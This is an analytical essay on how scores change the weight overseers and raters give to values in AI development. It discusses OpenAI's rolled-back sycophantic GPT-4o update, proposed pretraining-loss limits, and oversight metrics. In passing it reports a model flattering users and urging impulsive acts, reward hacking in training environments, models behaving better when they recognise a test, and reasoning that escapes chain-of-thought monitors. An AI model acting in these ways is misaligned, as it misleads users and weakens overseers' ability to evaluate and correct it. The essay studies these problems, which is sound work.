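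Dietz argues that errors compound when developers train AI judges on labels from people who have seen an AI system's proposals. But a shift in weights would not have to keep growing. Suppose raters would give accuracy 70% of the weight if they saw no scores, and the current reward model gives it 50%. If seeing the scores moves raters halfway toward the model, their labels will reflect a weight of 60%, enough to make them choose the less accurate medical answer. A new reward model trained on those labels would also give accuracy 60%. If each new group of raters starts at 70% and moves halfway toward the latest model, the error will halve each time. The next group's labels will reflect a weight of 65%, and they will choose the more accurate answer.

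But if the first raters' own values have changed, they will start the next round at 60%, the same as the new reward model. Nothing will move either the raters or the model back to 70%. Whether the loop preserves an error may therefore depend on whether raters return to their old weights when the scores are gone.

### An experiment on raters' weights

None of these experiments isolates a weight effect in people comparing AI answers. Researchers could test for one by giving raters pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other has a better tone. Every rater would read a verified list of the errors in each answer and a description of its tone. One group would see nothing else. A second group would also see an accuracy score calculated from the list of errors, and a third would instead see a tone score that matched the description.

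After making all their choices, the raters would judge the accuracy and tone of some of the answers. Suppose the accuracy score made raters more willing to accept a rude answer with fewer errors, and the tone score made them less willing. If the groups still agreed about the answers' accuracy and tone, the best explanation would be that the scores changed how much weight raters gave to each.

An overall reward score would need a different comparison, because raters could learn something from it about what other people prefer. Researchers could randomly show each rater scores from one of two reward models, as in the university admissions experiment, but choose models that clearly differ in how much they reward accuracy. If raters moved toward the trade-offs of the model whose scores they saw, while their beliefs about the answers stayed the same, they would be adopting that model's weights.

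The researchers could then train a new reward model on each group's labels and show its scores to new raters, to see whether the shift grows or shrinks from one reward model to the next. They could also bring back the original raters to judge new pairs without scores, to see whether the weight they give to different values has changed permanently.

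## Do measured results outweigh unmeasured concerns when AI models are released or limited?

A company's decision to release a model affects every answer the model goes on to give, while a rater's preference for the more pleasant of two answers affects one comparison. The company usually has numbers for some of the things it cares about and people's impressions of the rest. In April 2025, the two conflicted at OpenAI, which later published a detailed account of what it did.

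### The GPT-4o release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that reached users on 24 and 25 April. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It aimed to please users by flattering them, but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, which it calls offline evaluations, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. Experts inside the company also talked to the model, in what staff informally call "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

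None of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, but the testers did not flag it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update, citing positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

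The overseer choosing between models A and B is in a similar position to OpenAI, which had scores for users' approval but not for what the testers had noticed. OpenAI now says the release was the wrong decision.

The update also changed the balance among the reward signals used in training. OpenAI gives each signal its own weight, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

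Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while the signal from users gives the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 8. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 5.8 to 5.3. If it has 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 5.9 to 5.4. The weight changes here because developers change their formula, not because seeing a number changes what anyone cares about.

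If OpenAI rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up, the user test is less informative, because we would expect the model to do well on a test that counts them. The training and the test could therefore miss the same problems, which the testers were more likely to find by talking with the model.

### Did the staff care less, or believe the testers less?

OpenAI's staff may have cared about the model's behaviour as much as ever but thought the numbers were better evidence than a few people's impressions, which would be a belief effect.

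Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem that the automated tests don't detect, and testers suspect a problem in 80% of these bad updates and 40% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 bad ones and 36 good ones. Holding back a flagged update is then worthwhile only if releasing a bad one does more than 4.5 times as much harm (36/8) as delaying a good one. A manager who thinks it does 4 times as much harm will release the flagged update.

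The same manager would hold the update back if they believed the testers flagged only 20% of good updates, because the threshold would fall to 2.25. They would also hold it back if they kept their low opinion of the testers but gave more weight to the harm of a bad release, considering it 5 times as harmful. OpenAI's decision to release could reflect too little confidence in the testers, too little concern about behaviour, or both.

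The company's explanation is mostly about beliefs. The company describes the testers' reports as "subjective flags", and says it has since realised that the testers were noticing something its other tests missed. It also says that hands-on testing "should be valued more in final decision-making", which could mean treating the testers as more reliable or treating what they notice as more important.

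The release has other plausible explanations. A company has a commercial interest in shipping an update that users like, and each change in this one had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI also wrote about this release because it went badly. It may have released other updates over similar objections without harm, which would have given its staff good reason to discount a vague complaint. To find out, a researcher would need a record of every objection that testers made before a release, including those that proved unfounded.

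A value does not necessarily get extra weight because it has a score. OpenAI already had evaluations for deception and for hallucination (confidently stating things that are false), but it used them more to track progress than to block releases, so the scores had little direct effect on release decisions. The role a company's procedures give a score may matter as much as whether the score exists.

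### Stopping a model with and without a number

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Under this policy, a high approval rating can no longer make up for a serious concern about behaviour. Someone still has to decide which concerns are serious, because a company that blocked a release whenever one tester felt uneasy would release very little.

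OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. These tests measure a value that previously went unscored, but they don't protect against other problems that nobody has thought to measure.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company paused access after staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had not captured. It used the failures to build new evaluations, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

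Here, a concern without a score was enough to stop the model's use. But the decision was easier than the one about GPT-4o. An unwanted action that staff can describe is much easier to recognise as bad than a feeling that a model is slightly off, so based on evaluability, we would expect it to count for more. A company also loses less by pausing an internal trial than by cancelling a public release.

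In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Because these numbers were about safety, any extra weight on them would have made OpenAI more cautious. The decisive numbers for GPT-4o were about users' approval, and extra weight on those would have made the company less cautious. Whether scores make an organisation more or less careful therefore depends on which values it chooses to score.

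The two decisions don't show that the numbers got extra weight. GPT-6.1 Astra may have done so badly that OpenAI would have shelved it no matter how much weight the company gave to safety. The decisions were also 17 months apart, and the later model was more capable, so its mistakes could do more damage.

### One number for limiting progress

A release decision concerns one model, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a number to help limit how quickly the whole field builds more capable models. The number comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text.

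Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that always gives it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 4 for the first model and 2 for the second, as if they were choosing at random among 4 and 2 tokens. For both measures, a lower value means better prediction.

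In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models' loss and use it in shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not train a model past a limit until the company's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives Pachocki's reasons for relying on loss. Tests of specific tasks go out of date quickly because new models soon get nearly everything right. Loss has remained a consistent measure for years, and falls in loss have reliably come before new abilities. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to a model at about 0.76, they began solving long-open mathematical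 problems one after another. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

This argument uses a number as a reason to take unmeasured concerns seriously. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and a developer may similarly have no test for an ability that has never appeared before. Loss could give some warning that an unfamiliar ability is likely, though it can't identify the ability. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training, in which they reward a model for doing tasks well.

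Others agree that direct tests are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

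### Similar loss, different ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

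His evidence compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
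| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so the first four losses are not comparable with the last three. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher on capability than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

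The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its models improved greatly through later training. An official who watched only the loss would have seriously misjudged the models' progress over that period.

The link between loss and ability looks stronger in Anthropic's newest models. From Fable 5 to the company's most capable internal model in November 2026, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Five other models have losses between these two, and without the one from August, the index rises with every drop in loss. The August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, but its index was 1.6 points lower. Kaplan's examples with identical losses come mostly from a period when developers were finding out how much reinforcement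 learning could add, so they may exaggerate how misleading loss would be now.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much improvement a limit on loss would miss. He used 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit an equation that predicts a model's capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the improvement would have happened without any fall in loss (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

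If the same proportion held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that the proportion would hold, especially since a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into everything except pretraining. He also notes that halving the speed may be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount.

### Making loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise their measured loss without making the finished model any less capable. A company that wanted to stay within a limit could change the last part of its pretraining schedule, add a second training objective, or leave a mismatch between the format of the test data and that of its training data. Even without intending to cheat, a company could make ordinary technical choices that each raise the measured loss slightly, and it would have no reason to avoid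 them.

In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur, yet it could be extremely capable in every other way.

Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure does a company almost no harm. A capability index is harder to lower because it measures what customers want. To lower its score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

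### Moving the effort elsewhere

Kaplan says a limit on loss could also push companies toward smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, called environments. A badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score at the expense of what its developers wanted.

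机器之心 reports the results of an automated audit of four Claude models that went through this later training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest. Kaplan regards this as preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better. Four models are also too few to show that better pretraining caused the difference.

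Better pretraining may also make models harder to monitor. Developers monitor many models by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models with lower loss can do more work without writing their reasoning down. A limit on how low loss can go might therefore keep models easier to monitor while encouraging training that makes them more likely to misbehave. Kaplan accepts that better pretraining can make monitoring harder, but replies that the AI systems that monitor other models will improve with pretraining too. He considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk.

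### A poor measure or too much attention to it?

Kaplan's first objection concerns validity, meaning whether a number measures what people use it to measure. If two models have the same loss but very different abilities, an official who infers ability from loss will be misled, even if nobody has set a limit. The difficulty of comparing losses between companies is also a problem of validity. So is gaming, but the limit creates that problem, because it gives companies a reason to raise their loss, which makes loss a worse guide to ability.

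The objection about reinforcement learning concerns the focus on one measure. Even if loss perfectly measured what a model learns in pretraining and no company could manipulate it, a limit on loss would still draw effort toward reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. A better way of measuring loss might solve some of the validity problems, but it would not solve this one.

Even so, companies that moved their effort would be responding to an incentive, not showing a weight effect. A weight effect could occur among the officials who enforce the limit. If they see a new loss figure every month but only occasional written reports about deceptive behaviour, they might gradually give the behaviour less weight. They might also come to treat staying within the limit as safety itself, which would be surrogation. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about the measure, and neither has tested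 how people would respond to seeing it.

A limit also works like a pass mark. If the limit is 0.70, an official who checks only for compliance would treat models scoring 0.71 and 0.90 alike, although the first is much closer to the abilities that worry Pachocki.

Some American laws already use another number in this way. California and New York define the most advanced models partly by whether their training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than that, including some of the most capable in the world. A regulator who relied on the threshold alone would have missed them. Since June, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be 10²⁵ for large developers.

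The two companies are closer than this debate suggests, since both would use measures besides loss. Pachocki wants limits based on loss "and other measurements", and acknowledges that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures would make it harder for a company to satisfy the rules by shifting its effort to work that isn't measured, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

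### Anthropic's development metrics

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements for the public to follow: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on the company's systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and says it would expect them to change if companies agreed to slow down.

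These numbers describe how AI is built, so they could draw attention to things that a test of a finished model leaves out. They could also help outsiders hold Anthropic to account, but readers still have to decide how much weight to give each number. If AI takes over more of the research in the same year that oversight of AI agents improves, the numbers alone can't show whether the situation has become safer.

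How good a company's oversight looks also depends on whether the company reports it as a percentage or a count. Suppose AI agents take 1 million actions in a month and people or monitoring systems review 95% of them, leaving 50,000 unreviewed. A year later, the agents take 10 million actions in a month, and the share reviewed has risen to 99%. The percentage has improved, but the number of unreviewed actions has doubled to 100,000. Which figure matters more depends on whether the danger comes from the number of unreviewed actions or from something else, such as reviewers choosing the wrong ones to check. Experiments on how units affect judgment suggest that a dashboard showing only the percentage would leave many readers with a better impression than one showing only the count.

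The three measurements leave out other values. They do not measure whether a model is honest with its users, or whether the public wants companies to build more capable models at all.

Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor these metrics. Because they could examine internal processes as well as the published figures, they might learn about unmeasured concerns. If staff told them that a new model felt slightly off while every figure looked normal, they would have to make much the same judgment as OpenAI did about GPT-4o.

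## When is a change of weight a mistake?

After seeing how a GPT-4o update behaved with users, OpenAI said that releasing it had been the wrong decision. Most changes of weight never get such a clear test. If a score leads an overseer to give safety 1.6 times as much weight as before, anyone who calls the change a mistake needs a reason to think her old weight was better. Researchers disagree about whether there is such a reason, and some doubt that she had a settled weight to begin with.

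### The same facts in two forms

The argument that the change is a distortion starts from description invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, treat this principle as essential to any theory of rational choice. They count two descriptions as describing the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, agree that they do.

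They use a study of lung cancer treatments to illustrate how people violate it. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 survive each treatment.

| Treatment | Alive just after treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Some people choosing between surgery and radiation read how many patients survive, while others read how many die, such as 10 in 100 just after surgery and none during radiation. Of those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians. Subtracting either set of figures from 100 gives the other, so both groups had the same information. Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference by saying that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems like a bigger improvement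 than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

Quantification fixation seems to be the same kind of failure, at least when people had a key to the words or symbols, because they chose differently when only one attribute had a number than when both or neither did.

The new weight is also open to objection because of how it came about. The overseer's company may have a safety score only because a good automated test for safety already existed, while a test for honesty would have cost too much. If the score makes safety count for more, the amount of honesty the company will give up for a safer model depends partly on what tests cost. Nobody responsible for that policy chose to let the cost of tests affect it, and no fact about safety or honesty would justify doing so.

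This is a strong argument, but it has limits. When the same facts produced 18% in one group and 44% in the other, we can conclude from invariance that something went wrong, but not which description misled people. Invariance also applies only when the facts are the same. A safety score usually gives an overseer information that wasn't in the testers' notes, so she may have a good reason to decide differently after seeing it.

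### Quantities that people can't picture

A change of weight could also correct an earlier mistake. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes an experiment in which people read that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and said how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered only 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

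Kahneman and colleagues think that people picture one exhausted, oil-soaked bird, and that their feeling about this image determines how much they offer. The image is much the same however many birds die. The sums were too small for people to have run out of money for the extra birds. Researchers found similar results in four western American states, where residents would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

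An overseer may have the same difficulty with rare harms. Suppose one model invents a court case in one out of 100,000 conversations, and another in one out of 1,000. Testers might write down the same alarming story about each. With 10 million conversations a day, the first model would invent 100 cases and the second 10,000. If those figures lead the overseer to give more weight to frequency, her new weighting is probably closer to the right one.

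However, the number had almost no effect on the people who read about the birds. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people respond more to quantity when something draws their attention to it and they can judge whether it is high or low, for example because they have seen several quantities in turn. Even then, they tend to add quantity to the other features rather than multiply by it. Someone might think that a medical procedure is "quite painful, but it is short", although the total suffering depends on the pain multiplied by its duration. An overseer who adds frequency to severity in this way could give too much weight to a very common but trivial harm and too little to one that is both common and serious.

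How much people neglect quantity is also in dispute. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a defence of asking people what they would pay for public goods, challenges the claim that there have been few tests with separate groups of people, and identifies more than 30. But the argument for correction requires only that people sometimes give quantity too little weight, not that they ignore it completely, and that the number appears beside the value they were neglecting. The second condition may not be met, because a dashboard could just as easily put a number on a value that already had too much weight.

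### Choosing before having a preference

Both arguments assume that there is a right weight for the overseer to depart from or move toward. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, questions whether people usually have one. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences fits the third umpire best, since people often form their preferences while choosing, particularly when a choice is complex or unfamiliar.

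Some of his evidence comes from an experiment that he and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran at a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers compared two bets played with 25-cent chips. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier one gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one asked more for the riskier one.

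A price is an amount of money, so naming one seems to draw attention to the amounts a person could win. This violates procedure invariance, the principle that the method of asking for a preference should not change it. Choices about public policy show the same violation. In one study, 67% of people chose a road-safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. When the missing figure was the cost of the program that saved more lives, most people wrote less than its real cost of $55 million, which implies that they would have preferred the cheaper program at the real cost. Across all the missing figures, only 4% of the answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

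These people's choices imply one weight for a life compared with a dollar, and the blanks they filled in imply a very different one. Neither task is obviously the neutral one. Similarly, the overseer's "original" safety weight of 1 may be whatever she came up with when she had only testers' notes to read. If so, her new weight is different, but it can't be a distortion of her real one.

People who construct their preferences can still lose by being inconsistent. A gambler might price the riskier of two bets at 10 chips and the safer one at 8, but prefer to have the safer one. Someone could sell her the riskier bet for 10, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 8. She would have lost 2 chips without playing either bet, and could lose 2 more each time they repeated the trades. Some people in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments kept trading this way.

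After years of trying, economists made these reversals disappear in markets where people had repeated practice, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those people may have discovered what they wanted all along, or they may have learned from the penalties to construct their preferences more consistently. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* is closer to the first view, and treats many reversals as mistakes that people make when options are hard to compare. If that is right, a researcher might learn the overseer's real weights from pairs of models that are easy to compare, and use them to judge her harder choices. But this method assumes that she has stable weights, which Slovic doubts.

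### Side by side or one at a time

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, gives a reason for the overseer not to automatically trust the choice she makes when she can compare the models directly. A comparison provides more information, but it can also lead her to give too much weight to a difference that has little effect on anyone's life.

*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, a Conversable Economist blog post about the paper, describes one of his examples. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction. The other would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People who judged each candidate alone rated the second higher, but people who saw both preferred the first.

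The number of jobs, like the number of entries in a music dictionary, is hard to judge alone, so someone who sees only one candidate may go mainly by the criminal record. Someone who sees both will notice the difference of 4,000 jobs, but may pay too little attention to the conviction. Which choice is better depends on how much good the jobs would do and what can be inferred from the conviction about how the candidate would behave in office, not on whether voters saw one candidate or both.

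Sunstein thinks the better method depends on the purpose of the decision, such as improving consumers' welfare or preventing discrimination. He thinks a broader "global evaluation" would be much better in some circumstances but is often not feasible. An overseer comparing two models that refuse 97.1% and 97.4% of dangerous requests may have the same problem as the voters who saw both candidates. She can see at once which model refuses more, but the gap may be too small to matter to the models' users.

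Sunstein also points out that sellers can exploit either method. A developer who wants approval for a model could show it alone, presenting its best result in a form anyone can judge and its worst as an unfamiliar index. Or the developer could show it beside a rival that does slightly worse on one prominent test. The overseer therefore can't tell just from whether she saw the options alone or side by side if a change of weight was a mistake, although it helps to know who chose the display and why.

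### Four standards applied to one case

Whether a change of weight is a mistake depends on what we mean by a mistake. In an invented case, an overseer at a software company approves or rejects requests from AI agents, such as a request to change a live database. She reads a description of what the agent wants to do and who is waiting for it. For a month, she sees the risk of an outage as a coloured bar, with a key that gives the percentage for each length. The next month, a risk score beside the bar shows the same risk as a percentage.

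She gets 1,000 similar requests each month. She rejects 100 in the first month and 180 in the second. The 80 extra rejections are all requests with a 5% risk, which she used to approve. Her estimates of the risk are accurate in both months, so the score has changed how much weight she gives to risk rather than how large she thinks it is.

**Inconsistency across equivalent displays.** The bar and the percentage give the same facts, so she should have treated these requests the same way in both months. By this standard she made a mistake, but the mistake could have been approving them in the first month or rejecting them in the second. The standard is easy to use because an experimenter can apply it without deciding how bad an outage is, but for the same reason it can't guide her next decision.

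**A change is a mistake if the person rejects it on reflection.** A colleague shows her 20 of the requests in both forms and explains what happened. She stands by the rejections, saying she had been too worried about keeping engineers waiting. By this standard, her new weight is not a mistake. It would have been one if she had been embarrassed and gone back to her old decisions.

Reflection works best when a person can see an error clearly. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Taking the other option in each pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which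 is $10 better whatever happens. People were very surprised to learn this, and everyone who saw the combined versions chose the better one.

The overseer has no such proof, and her answer may depend on which display she sees when she reflects. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) recounts a similar difficulty from a debate between Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden. Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited coverage and prefers to keep it. If she would have been just as content with an expensive plan had she started on that one, her judgment of which plan is better depends on where she started. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends a working presumption in favour of respecting people's choices, but the overseer has made two conflicting choices, and the presumption could apply to either.

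**Worse outcomes by an agreed measure.** The company measures outcomes in hours of staff time. Each rejection delays work by 3 hours, and each outage takes 50 hours to repair. At a 5% risk, the 80 requests would have caused about 4 outages, so rejecting them saves 200 hours of repairs but adds 240 hours of delays. The change is a mistake, because rejecting a request is worthwhile only if the risk is above 3/50, or 6%. But if the company also counted the time its customers lose, the total for each outage might be 100 hours. The extra rejections would then save 400 hours and add 240 hours of delays.

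In Chang and colleagues' hiring task, participants' pay was a clear measure of whether a change of weight was a mistake. But overseers who must weigh safety against honesty often have no measure that everyone accepts, and to choose one they would first have to decide how much weight each value should get.

By one standard, a change of weight is a mistake when it **departs from weights set by a legitimate authority**. The company's safety board, which decides how much risk to accept, told overseers to reject any request with a risk above 4%. The overseer broke this rule in the first month and followed it in the second, so the score helped the overseer correct a mistake. If the board had set the limit at 8%, the same 80 rejections would have been wrong.

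| Standard | First month, approving at 5% risk | Second month, rejecting at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | One of the two is a mistake | One of the two is a mistake |
| Her own reflection | Mistake | Not a mistake |
| Hours of staff time | Not a mistake | Mistake |
| The board's limit | Mistake | Not a mistake |

The board's limit probably matters most here, because the overseer is deciding on the company's behalf and her own feelings about delays shouldn't replace its policy. But the limit takes up staff time, so the board may need to explain what else it is protecting or change the rule. The standard also requires an authority to have set the weights. If the board had only told overseers to "take risk seriously", she would have had no way to tell whether 5% was too much. In Green and Chen's loan cases, where the score seemed to make people harsher, participants knew the purpose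 of the loans but not how many defaults the government would accept to achieve it.

No board has the right to set the weights for a choice about a person's own life, such as which hotel to book, so reflection seems a better standard.

### If people don't notice the change

Green and Chen concluded that people don't notice when a score changes how they decide, though their evidence was indirect. If further research confirmed this conclusion, people who hold each position would have to abandon part of it.

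People who see a distortion could no longer rely on overseers to object. They would also have to accept that an unnoticed influence isn't necessarily bad. An experienced doctor may have learned to give a symptom more weight without being able to say when or why, and her patients may be better off for it. People who see a distortion would still need to show that the new weight was wrong, or that the overseer would consider the two displays equivalent if shown them side by side.

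People who regard the change as a correction would have to admit that the overseer did not decide that the value deserved more weight. She was lucky that the score measured a value she had been neglecting, and a score for a value she already weighted too heavily would have influenced her just as easily. They could still defend the new weight by its results or by a policy that it happened to match, but not by claiming that she learned from the score what matters.

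Slovic would have to concede the most. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, points out that if people construct their preferences, the process used to elicit them matters. Slovic accepts that people can justify a decision in quite different ways, as long as they have thought through their reasons. He also agrees that a good process is transparent, logical and not arbitrary. An overseer who doesn't know that a number changed her weights hasn't gone through such a process, even if she had no earlier weights for it to distort.

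He describes a similar problem that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about informed consent in medicine. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps construct those preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. A dashboard designer has the same kind of influence over an overseer, but may never meet her and may think the job is only to report the facts.

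## What reduces an unwanted change of weight?

If a company thinks a safety score leads its overseers to give safety too much weight, it can change what they see, when they see it, or the rules they follow. Researchers have tested several such remedies, but mostly to find out whether they make people more accurate or less likely to accept wrong advice. A remedy could do both without changing how much weight people give each value.

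### Giving every value the same format

If a value with a number counts for more because numbers are easier to compare, then giving both values numbers, or describing both in words, should remove the advantage. Of the possible remedies, this one has the best evidence that it affects weights. In Chang and colleagues' promotion experiment, people made similar choices whether they saw both attributes as numbers or both as words. But they had a key explaining the words, which an overseer reading testers' notes does not have.

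A good number for honesty is hard to find. Suppose the company writes a test of 500 short factual questions, and model A does only slightly worse than model B. The testers had mostly caught A bluffing in long conversations, which the test doesn't cover. The overseer had put B's lead on honesty at 3 points, but after seeing the test results, she thinks it is only 1. Her weights are equal again, as the company intended, but her sum is now 2 − 1 = 1. She still picks A, because she now underestimates B's lead on honesty instead of giving honesty too little weight.

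Putting the safety score into words avoids that problem but loses information. Models that refuse 97.1% and 99.8% of dangerous requests might both be described as refusing "nearly all" of them, although the first answers 29 in every 1,000 and the second answers 2. *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients' decision making*, a survey in China, found a similar loss with star ratings. Patients who saw numbers had about 2.6 times the odds of correctly identifying low-performing physicians as patients who saw stars, but the format made no reliable difference to how well patients identified high performers.

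A compromise would be to have each tester rate honesty out of 10, and to show the overseer all the ratings beside the notes. She would then have numbers for both values, and could see from a wide spread of ratings that the testers disagreed.

### Comparing options side by side

*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) tested whether comparing candidates directly makes employers rely less on gender stereotypes. Students acting as employers saw a candidate's gender and first-round score on a task, and earned $1 for each correct answer their hire gave in the second round. They could hire a candidate they had seen or a random person from a pool with an average first-round score of 10. Some employers saw one candidate, and others saw a man and a woman together.

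One of the tasks was adding up two-digit numbers. The first-round score predicted second-round performance but gender did not, although people tend to associate this task with men.

| Candidate for the arithmetic task | Hired when seen alone | Hired when seen beside the other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

The woman's share rose when employers saw two candidates, even though they then had three options instead of two, which we would expect to lower each candidate's share somewhat. Across this task and a word puzzle, about 51% of employers who judged one candidate at a time hired the below-average performer, compared with about 8% of those who compared two.

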